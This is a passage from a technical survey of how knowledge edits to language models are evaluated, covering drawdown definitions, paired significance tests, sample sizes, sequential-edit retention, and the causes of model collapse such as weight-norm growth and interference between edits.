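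A more serious difficulty is that embedding stability probably counts some changes within the edit's scope as damage. A slightly noisy version of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is still close to the edit prompt, so a good edit should probably change the model's response to it, just as it should for a rewording. Liu, Chen and colleagues' own editor, which keeps the model's behaviour steady on such noisy inputs during the edit, shows signs of this conflict. When they reduced the noise so that the editor protected inputs closer to the edit, the neighbourhood score rose from 77.65 to 80.32, but success on rewordings fell from 90.90 to 90.15. The loss is small, but it suggests that embedding stability should be used to find unexpected changes rather than to rank editors.

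### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Did the new answer spread to similar subjects? | Neighbourhood score, next to the base model's score |
| Did the model lose facts it knew? | Share of the base model's correct answers that are still correct in free generation |
| Did its behaviour change, even slightly? | KL divergence on out-of-scope prompts |
| How often did its most likely next token change? | Top-1 overlap |
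| Can it still answer other questions about the edited subject? | Same-subject questions, scored separately |
| Does mentioning the edit disturb other answers? | CounterFact+ prompts, minus the base model's own drop |
| Are there changes that the written prompts miss? | Noisy embeddings, followed by a check with real questions |

The second and fifth rows matter most to a developer correcting a fact in a working product, because they concern wrong answers that users would notice. A researcher comparing two similar editors should add KL divergence and overlap, which can show differences that the neighbourhood score misses. The same-subject result shouldn't be averaged with the others. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' test, SERAC's combined preservation score was 51.4%, far from its score on either kind of question.

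## Measuring the loss of general performance

An edit that leaves neighbouring facts unchanged can still damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or grammar. Model-editing researchers call this damage "drawdown". They have calculated it in three ways, and the results for the same model can differ by a factor of 20 or more.

### Three definitions of drawdown

Sinitsin and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, averaged the absolute change in test error over $N$ separate edits. With $f$ for the base model and $f_i$ for the model after edit $i$, their drawdown is

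$$\mathrm{DD}_{2020}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathrm{err}(f_i)-\mathrm{err}(f)\big|.$$

Because of the absolute value, an edit that lowers the error by one point counts the same as one that raises it by one point.

In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues kept the sign. Their drawdown is the fall in accuracy on data other than the edit, or the rise in perplexity for models that generate text:

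$$\mathrm{DD}_{2021}=\mathrm{acc}(f)-\mathrm{acc}(f_e)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{ppl}(f_e)-\mathrm{ppl}(f).$$

In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues counted changed answers on the out-of-scope set $O(e)$, whether or not the answers were correct:

$$\mathrm{DD}_{2022}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in O(e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_e(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

For dialogue, where many replies are acceptable, they replaced the count with KL divergence. This 2022 formula for drawdown is almost the same as the one Sinitsin and colleagues had used to define locality; they had used "drawdown" for a different measure.

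Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 control questions before and after an edit:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 45 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 40 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 215 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.5%, so the 2020 and 2021 definitions both give a drawdown of 0.005. The 2022 definition gives 0.135, 27 times as much, because $50+45+40=135$ answers changed. If a second edit swaps the counts of 50 and 45, accuracy rises by half a percentage point. Averaged over the two edits, drawdown is still 0.005 under the 2020 definition and 0.135 under the 2022 definition, but it is zero under the 2021 definition.

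Published figures show similar gaps. MEND's drawdown was 0.011 after 25 simultaneous edits in the MEND paper and 0.187 after only ten in the SERAC paper. The papers also used different models, so the difference in definition may not explain the whole gap. The SERAC paper warns in a footnote against comparing the two papers' drawdowns.

None of the three definitions directly gives the share of previously correct answers that the edit broke, which here is 50 out of 700, or 7.1%. The 45 newly correct answers offset most of that loss in the average, but they don't help a user whose question the model no longer answers correctly.

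Accuracy can also hide damage if the base model hasn't fully learned the test's format. In the MEND paper, the large T5 models had a drawdown below 0.001 with every editor. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the edits, which were also question-answer pairs, gave the models some extra training in question answering.

Averages over several tasks can also hide losses, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its editor kept over 96% of the base model's average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. It also gives the mean absolute change per task, which applies the 2020 idea to tasks instead of edits. Its results for each task show a larger decline on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, than on most of the other tasks.

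### Sampling error

A half-point loss on 1,000 questions might be chance, since a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) worked out the statistics for models compressed to save memory, and the same calculation applies to edited models.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that go from right to wrong, and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. The loss of accuracy and its approximate standard error, if the edit did no real harm, are

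$$\hat\delta=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.5 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{95}/1000$, or about 1 point. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.4.

Treating the two accuracies as independent, even though both models answered the same questions, gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the difference. That is too high because most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't affect the difference. Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake inflates the standard error about 2.2 times for a typical compressed model, with 50% accuracy and 10% of questions changing between right and wrong.

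They recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the $b+c$ questions whose score changed. If the edit was harmless, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 95 times gives at least 50 heads about 34% of the time, so the example is no evidence of harm. If 60 questions had instead gone from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by 2.5 points. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 95 tosses only about 0.7% of the time. An evaluator who treated the two accuracies as independent would calculate a probability of about 11% and could mistake the loss for chance.

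Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change, since only changed scores help measure the loss. They cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful questions. But accuracy on the reduced set no longer measures the model's overall ability.

The paired test requires the same questions, prompts and scoring code before and after the edit. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the scoring code's rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.232 to 0.566. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors and question-level differences, and gives a separate standard-error formula for questions that come in related groups.

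A model's answers can change between runs even without an edit, because the order in which hardware adds up rounded numbers can alter the output. This can happen even when the model always picks the most probable token. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9% in reasoning models from such causes. An evaluator should therefore test the unedited model twice and measure how much the two runs disagree.

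### How many questions it takes to rule out a loss

A test that finds no significant loss hasn't shown that there is none, because a small enough test finds nothing. Singh's alternative is to declare in advance the largest acceptable change, $m$, and then test whether the true change is smaller. If $p$ is the share of questions whose score changes, the number of questions needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 p.$$

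The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and give an 80% chance of declaring them equivalent if the true difference is zero. With $p=0.095$ and a margin of 2 points, the example needs 1,469 questions, so 1,000 was too few. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, Singh found that 14% of scores typically change after compression. At that rate, a 2-point margin needs 2,164 questions and a 1-point margin needs 8,656.

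Editing papers often measure general performance on small test sets. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) tracks general ability over 10,000 edits with 200 MMLU questions and 200 sentiment questions. If editing changes the score on 14% of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so a 5-point drop could be chance. The coding test HumanEval has only 164 problems. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error for one model with 50% accuracy is 4 points, but comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over several answers per problem can reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 or 2 points. *FisherEdit* found losses for AlphaEdit on HumanEval, among other tests, and a difference of a few points there means little without an error bar.

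Identical accuracy also doesn't guarantee that two models behave the same. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. Accuracy was exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already found that accuracy usually stayed within 2% while 5% or more of the answers changed. The compressed models with many changed answers also did significantly worse in longer conversations, so the changes weren't just harmless noise.

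### Choosing the tests

No single test covers general performance, so an evaluator has to combine several:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary text | How well the model predicts each next token | Lost knowledge or reasoning |
| MMLU | Choosing the right answer from four | Incoherent writing |
| Short language tasks | Sentiment, grammar, paraphrase, inference | Anything that takes more than a label |
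| Maths and coding problems | Several correct steps in a row | Losses in models that could barely do them before |
| Free generation | Repetition and incoherence | Factual errors, unless someone checks for them |
| Safety tests | Truthfulness, recognition of hate speech | Whether the model refuses harmful requests |

**Perplexity** over $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{ppl}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

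A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and responds to small changes. *FisherEdit*, for example, reports a rise from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred questions. It doesn't suit every model, however. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses accuracy instead, because evaluators can only estimate the perplexity of such models by random sampling, which adds noise.

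**Multiple-choice** accuracy can't fall much below chance if the evaluator takes the most probable of the four letters, so a ruined model still scores about 25% on MMLU. A weak base model that already scores 25% can't show any loss with this method. If the evaluator instead looks for a letter in the generated text, a ruined model that produces only gibberish scores 0%.

**Short language tasks** are the most common choice in editing papers. *MetaKE* uses several, each for a different skill. The grammar test CoLA, for instance, should reveal damage to the model's handling of sentence structure. A model can score well on a paraphrase test without telling the pairs apart. If two thirds of the sentence pairs match, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.80. In *ManiEdit* (2026), by contrast, two rival editors reduced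 a Qwen model's scores to nearly zero on three tests with two possible answers each. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

**Maths and code** tasks can expose damage earlier, since one wrong step makes the answer wrong. In a 2024 case study, Llama 2 7B had to work out a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited model correctly answered 366. After 50 ROME edits, it wrote "3 * 3 = 9" and answered 9, still in readable English. After 100 edits, it only repeated "4."

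### Should We Really Edit Language Models?

That case study comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, which was one of the first broad tests of general ability after editing. They applied CounterFact edits one after another and then ran full benchmarks, including more than 14,000 MMLU questions. For Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.9% on MMLU before any edit, the results were:

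| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 24.0 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 0 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, reduced the score to zero within ten edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models produced only empty or random text, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect. They concluded that most existing editors were suitable for a few dozen edits at most.

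The flat columns for PMET and MEND don't necessarily mean that these were good editors, because the study deliberately left out edit success. When Yang, Sun and colleagues later used MEND to make 1,000 edits in a row, almost none succeeded in the realistic test. How well PMET preserved general performance also depended on the model. On Mistral 7B, it reduced every score to zero after 20 edits.

Some of the study's broader findings look weaker in its own tables, including Li and colleagues' claim that editing harms all abilities roughly equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score, which fell from 14.4% to 9.9%. An evaluator who ran only MMLU would have seen almost no loss.

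They also report that larger models resist damage better, based on tests of the Pythia family. Those models scored between 24% and 28% on MMLU before editing, about what guessing gives. After ten ROME edits, a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters still scored 25.5%, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6%. They report that chat models hold up better, but the scores given for the chat and base versions of Llama 2 after ROME edits are almost identical, even on GSM8K, where the two differed by six points before editing. Both sets of scores may come from the same model.

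The safety results show how a broken model can seem to improve. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hate speech with two possible answers, Mistral 7B rose from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, when its MMLU score was zero. Many other broken models scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33%. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the models gave the same answer to every question. The chat version of Mistral did get worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, falling from 39.2% to 26.4% after 50 ROME edits. Its MMLU score also fell by 12 points, so the damage doesn't seem to be specific to safety.

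Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) got different results for two of the editors in their survey, *Editing the Mind of Giants*. They made up to 40 zsRE edits to GPT-J and tested question answering, sentiment, reasoning and summarization. Performance fell significantly after 10 to 20 edits with MEND and did not change at all with GRACE, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found on Llama 2. Hsueh and colleagues suggest that GRACE's stored edits never became active because the test questions were so unlike them. Both studies found that ROME does damage after fewer edits than MEMIT, but the conflicting results for MEND and GRACE show that an editor's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

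Newer editors can make more edits before a model loses general performance. *ManiEdit* reports near-original ability after 500 edits with long passages of text, on a model that two older editors had ruined after 100. However, *ManiEdit*, like *EngramEdit*, tests its own editor.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) looked for a loss that the usual benchmarks don't cover. Many AI products retrieve documents for the model to read before it answers. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model can follow the document or keep its own answer. Anand tested whether 1,000 edits affected this choice for unedited facts.

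Let $y_{\text{mem}}$ be the answer the unedited model gives to question $q$ without a document, and $y_{\text{alt}}$ a competing answer. After the model has read a passage $c$, Anand computes

$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c).$$

A positive margin means the model prefers the competing answer, and a large margin in either direction means a strong preference. Each fact came with four passages. One agreed with the model's own answer, one gave the alternative as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain falsehood, and one backed the falsehood with an unsupported claim to authority. A good model should accept the update and reject the falsehoods.

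The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and CounterFact edits. Anand started with 500 test facts and kept the 174 that the base model answered correctly and confidently in three phrasings. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and a gentle and an aggressive version of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the original weights.

The main score is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. A product can decline to answer when the model is unsure, but this only helps if the model's confident decisions are usually right. To test that, Anand sorts the decisions from the largest margin to the smallest, ignoring the sign. He accepts only the most confident decision, then the top two, and so on. At each step, the coverage is the share of decisions accepted, and the risk is the error rate among them. The AURC is the average risk over all levels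 of coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose a model makes five decisions which, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13. If the order after an edit is wrong, right, right, right, wrong, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.50. Accuracy is 60% both times, but the model's confidence is nearly useless after the edit. Multiplying all the margins by the same positive number wouldn't change the AURC, since it depends only on their order.

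These are the results after 1,000 edits:

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins (base = 1) | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

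Gentle LoRA left MMLU unchanged but raised the AURC about 20 times as much as the noise did. Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Both gentle LoRA and MEMIT made the model worse at separating good documents from bad ones, though gentle LoRA mostly made it more likely to keep its own answers and MEMIT made it more likely to follow documents.

### What the controls rule out

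The no-edit control ran the whole evaluation on an unchanged model and reproduced the original scores exactly, so the testing code didn't cause the harm. The noise control, which made random changes as large as the edits to the same layers, showed that the size of the weight change doesn't explain the harm either.

Anand also increased the noise in five steps to see whether ordinary damage would raise the AURC. At the strongest setting, MMLU fell to 0.3725 and perplexity rose to 25.97, but the AURC rose by only 0.088, less than with gentle LoRA or MEMIT. Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places, but it may still have reduced accuracy. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 0.0025, which implies about 400 questions, and a test of that size could easily miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points. The noise experiment makes it unlikely that such a small loss caused the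 whole rise in AURC with gentle LoRA.

The shuffled-target control gave each edit the new answer from a different edit, to test whether the content of the edits mattered. After 100 edits, shuffled training had narrowed the spread of margins to 0.45 of the original, about as much as the aggressive LoRA edits did (0.49). Anand therefore treats the aggressive LoRA result as a side effect of fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled versions had ruined the model, so they couldn't serve as a comparison. The published scores also don't include a shuffled version of gentle LoRA. It remains possible that any long run of fine-tuning on short answers would do the same harm, whether or not the answers were new facts.

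To test whether the harm would affect a real product, Anand built a small retrieval system that returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% for the unedited model to 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches rarely return such a mix, so this is a stress test. Across five versions of the model, a larger rise in AURC was associated with lower accuracy. For individual facts, the margin after editing predicted failures fairly well with gentle LoRA but barely better than chance with MEMIT.

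There is fairly little evidence outside the main experiment. Only 66 test facts from zsRE passed the filter. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, gentle LoRA raised the AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three increases are well above the noise control, so the harm seems real on this model too, but its size is uncertain.

### Models that collapsed with perfect edit scores

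After 1,000 edits, three of Anand's five combinations of model and editor scored about as well on MMLU as guessing would. Qwen fell to 0.2750 after AlphaEdit, and Mistral scored 0.2425 after MEMIT and 0.2125 after aggressive LoRA. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal, so reporting only those two scores would have made all three edited models look like successes.

Perplexity wouldn't have been a reliable substitute for MMLU. It tripled with gentle LoRA, though the MMLU score didn't change. With MEMIT on shuffled targets, perplexity rose only from 9.80 to 14.65, while MMLU fell to 0.2825.

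These editors may not always collapse at 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit left Qwen at 0.2450 and 0.5175 when the same edits were made in two other orders. It also did much better with what appear to be batches of 200 edits (0.5750) than with batches of 50 (0.2275). Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's losses on Llama 3 8B came mostly after 5,000 edits. Anand also used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other knowledge. This saved computing time but may have made both editors more destructive than they would be with their published settings.

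A collapse is easy to detect, whatever its cause. Qwen went from about 251 right answers out of 400 to 110, a drop large enough to detect with a 200-question test. Developers can run a short MMLU test after every batch of edits, and use the test with thousands of questions only on a model they intend to release.

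## Testing many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date takes repeated edits, so an editing method also has to work on a model it has already changed. Whether a test measures this depends on which weights each edit starts from. In single editing, the evaluator restores the base model before every new edit. In batch editing, one update writes many facts into the base model. In sequential editing, each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. Many papers combine batch and sequential editing, so "10,000 edits" can mean 10,000 updates with one fact each or 100 updates with 100 facts each.

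In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) made up to 125 edits in a single update. As the batch grew from 1 edit to 125, success fell from 0.98 to 0.67 and drawdown rose from 0.002 to 0.012. About 41 of the 125 edits failed, but the model lost little accuracy elsewhere. This experiment measured how many facts fit into one update, and a good result doesn't mean the method will work for repeated updates. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied MEND to GPT-J one edit at a time, and the model forgot the earlier facts almost instantly. One likely reason is that MEND's networks are trained on the base model's gradients, and each edit makes the model less like the base model.

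### What to measure at each checkpoint

The evaluator applies the edits in a fixed order and pauses at set checkpoints, for example after 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 edits. At each checkpoint, the evaluator measures success on the newest edits, success on all earlier ones, locality and general performance.

Let $f_0$ be the base model and $f_t$ the model after $t$ edits. Let $s_i(f)$ be 1 if model $f$ gives the intended new answer for edit $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Immediate success over the last $w$ edits is

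$$I(t)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}s_i(f_i),$$

where each edit gets its test right after the editor makes it. Retention is the share of earlier edits that worked at first and still hold:

$$R(t)=\frac{\sum_{i<t}s_i(f_i)\,s_i(f_t)}{\sum_{i<t}s_i(f_i)}.$$

Many papers report only the share of all edits that pass at the end, which mixes initial success with retention. Suppose 490 of 1,000 edits pass at the end. With one editor, 980 worked at first and half of those later failed, so retention is 0.50. With another, only 500 ever worked, but 490 of them still hold, so retention is 0.98. The first editor's later edits undo many of its earlier ones, while half of the second editor's edits never work at all.

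Testing every earlier edit at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, but a random sample is usually enough. If retention is around 0.90, a sample of 500 edits gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The evaluator should leave out any edit that a later one deliberately replaces, since the model is supposed to lose it, and any neighbourhood prompt whose answer a later edit is meant to change.

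### Locality against the original model

At every checkpoint, the reference for locality should be $f_0$. Comparing $f_t$ with $f_{t-1}$ measures only the damage from the latest edit, which can be tiny even when the total is large. Suppose that each edit independently alters 0.1% of unrelated answers. A comparison with the previous step then gives 99.9% agreement every time. After 1,000 edits, however, the share of answers that have changed at least once is

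$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Some of these answers will have changed back. If every question had only two possible answers, about 43% would differ from the original at that point. With many possible answers, few would change back by chance, and the share that differs would stay close to 63%.

Some recent papers nevertheless use the previous step. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, edit models that handle images as well as text, and define locality as the average over unrelated inputs $x$ of

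$$\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_{t-1}}(\cdot\mid x))\big).$$

This measure is 1 if the latest edit changed nothing. A model that has already collapsed can score well on it, because it may differ little from the collapsed model one step earlier. Their results for MEND on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5 may be an example. After 100 edits to answers about images, reliability was 1.1%, but locality was 75.3% on text and 61.7% on images. In general tests, the model's accuracy at counting objects and detecting their presence was near zero. On image captions, however, MEND's locality fell to 25.5% and 31.3%, so the measure doesn't always miss a collapse.

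*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also defines a successful edit as one that leaves out-of-scope answers unchanged from the previous step. This is reasonable for a single edit, but a long run of edits also needs a comparison with $f_0$.

### Gradual decline, then collapse

Gupta and colleagues were among the first to track models throughout a long series of edits. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits, with no subject repeated within a set, and applied them one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Every ten edits or so, they checked the earlier edits and ran four tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests, using 200 examples per task.

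At first, ROME's immediate success stayed close to 100%, while the neighbourhood score fell steadily, GLUE scores declined, and the model forgot a slowly growing share of earlier edits. Then, at some point between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the set, the model suddenly forgot almost all earlier edits and could no longer do the language tasks, and new edits stopped working. Gupta and colleagues call the two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes never had the sudden phase. It wrote new facts about as reliably as ROME, but at any time the model remembered only a handful of the earlier ones, which shows why retention needs its own score.

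With ROME, a single edit often caused the collapse. When Gupta and colleagues applied one of these "disabling edits" to a fresh model, that edit alone ruined it. Disabling edits moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. As Xu and colleagues note, later work traced ROME's failures partly to its use of two different key vectors, so the early collapses don't show that every long sequence of edits must end in collapse.

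Models edited with MEMIT forgot roughly a third as many facts as those edited with ROME, and collapsed only after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when applied first, which suggests that damage from earlier edits had accumulated. GPT-J mostly kept its GLUE scores until the collapse, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

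### How long newer editors last

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, applied all 20,877 edits in their version of CounterFact, with one fact per update. When they edited Llama 3 8B with the earlier methods MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit, its scores on GLUE-style tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. With their method, which adds one step to AlphaEdit, the model avoided this collapse through all 20,877 edits, although its paraphrase recognition declined noticeably.

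They define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which a combined score drops to 60 or less:

$$\mathrm{CP@60}=\min\{t:\mathrm{Score}(t)\le 60\}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, success on rewordings and the neighbourhood score. Because the test runs only at checkpoints, the actual crossing happens somewhere between that checkpoint and the one before. The final results for Llama 3 suggest why the threshold is so high (the combined scores here follow from the other three):

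| Editor | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighbours | Combined | Efficacy on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 11.7 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 22.3 |
| AlphaEdit with norm anchor | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 93.2 |

MEMIT's CounterFact scores are what a ruined model would produce, though they look like half a success. For a given edit, a model that ignores the prompt prefers the same one of the two answers on every prompt. If that is the new answer, the edit and its rewordings pass and all the neighbours fail; if it is the old answer, the reverse happens. Efficacy and the neighbourhood score then add up to 100, as they do here before rounding. The zsRE score shows the collapse directly because it requires the right answer to be the most probable one.

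In the last row too, a loss is not visible in the combined score. The neighbourhood score fell 29 points below the unedited model's, so the model suffered a lot of damage without reaching the collapse point. The benefit of the norm anchor depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit ended the same run with a combined score of about 69 without the anchor and 70 with it.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, tested editors at three lengths, again with one fact per update. These are the shares of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the model's most probable one:

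| Editor | Llama 3: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J: 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit would have ranked last of the three methods on Llama 3 if the test had stopped at 300 edits. By 10,000 edits, even BetaEdit's success rate had fallen by a quarter, and the model got 10.2% of neighbouring facts right, down from 21.8% before editing.

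### Growing weights

Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain collapse by a feedback loop in the size of the edited weight matrix $W$. Before edit $n$, the matrix returns an old value of length $a$ for the subject's key, which has length $c$. The editor changes it to return a new value, $v_n^{\text{new}}$, of length $b$. With the simplest form of the update, the squared norm of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) changes by

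$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{c^2}.$$

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In runs with MEMIT, both values became longer as the matrix grew, but the new value lengthened faster. The larger matrix caused the editor to produce a longer new value, and writing that value enlarged the matrix further.

Growth of this kind is roughly exponential. If each edit multiplies the squared norm by 1.001, it grows to 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000. Limiting the size of each update slows the growth but doesn't stop the feedback that causes it, because small updates can still all go in the same direction.

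The norm anchor breaks the loop by giving every new value the same length. Before the run, the researchers make 1,000 trial edits to the original model and calculate a typical length $\tau$. They then rescale each new value before writing it:

$$v_n^{\text{new}}\leftarrow\frac{\tau}{\|v_n^{\text{new}}\|}\,v_n^{\text{new}}.$$

The anchor moved AlphaEdit's collapse point on Llama 3 from 4,000 edits to beyond the end of the run. It didn't weaken single edits in a separate test of 1,000, so weaker edits don't explain the delay. This intervention is better evidence that growing weights cause collapse than the correlation between norms and failures. But MEMIT with the anchor still reached its collapse point after 1,500 edits, up from 400, so growing weights can't be the whole explanation.

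### Interference between edits

A second cause is that edits disturb one another. As the Louvre example in the first section showed, an edit moves the output for any other key that overlaps with its own, including the keys of earlier edits. How much these disturbances add up depends on their directions. If 1,000 later edits each move an earlier fact's value by 0.001, the total is 1 when they all move it in the same direction, but typically about 0.03 when the directions are random, because most of the movement cancels out.

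Li and colleagues found the second pattern in a run of ten MEND edits. The later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. Ten edits are too few to show how common this is, but the result fits the rapid forgetting that Gupta and colleagues saw with MEND.

History-aware editors try to prevent interference by protecting the keys of earlier edits. For MEMIT, the update for edit $t$ becomes

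$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^\top\Big(k_tk_t^\top+\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the change required at the edit's own key, and $K_0$ contains keys sampled from the model's existing knowledge. The sum over earlier keys shrinks the update in directions that previous edits have used.

In *BetaEdit*, success after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 was 95.6% with this term and 0 without it, and the MMLU score was 59.8 with it and 10.0 without it. The MMLU score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the four answer letters. A model that always picks the same letter gets about 10, so the model edited without the term probably did that. Adding random keys in place of the real history also limited weight growth to some extent, but it noticeably reduced editing performance.

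The protection works only if the keys are reasonably distinct. Liu, Liu and Li also tried taking the keys from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject's name. Even with the history term, success on Llama 3 fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero after 2,000. They warn that several edits to the same subject could cause the same problem. A test stream in which every subject appears once is therefore easier than real use, where a developer might correct five facts about one company.

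AlphaEdit has another problem, which *BetaEdit* calls knowledge leakage. Because its projection is approximate, each edit slightly changes the output for the protected keys, and over 2,000 edits the total change was often larger than with MEMIT. BetaEdit adds a penalty for this leakage and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. If either part was removed, success on Llama 3 was zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits.

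### Damage to the main directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at the structure of the weight matrix instead of its size. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that by the strength $\sigma_i$, and produces output along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ affect the output most.

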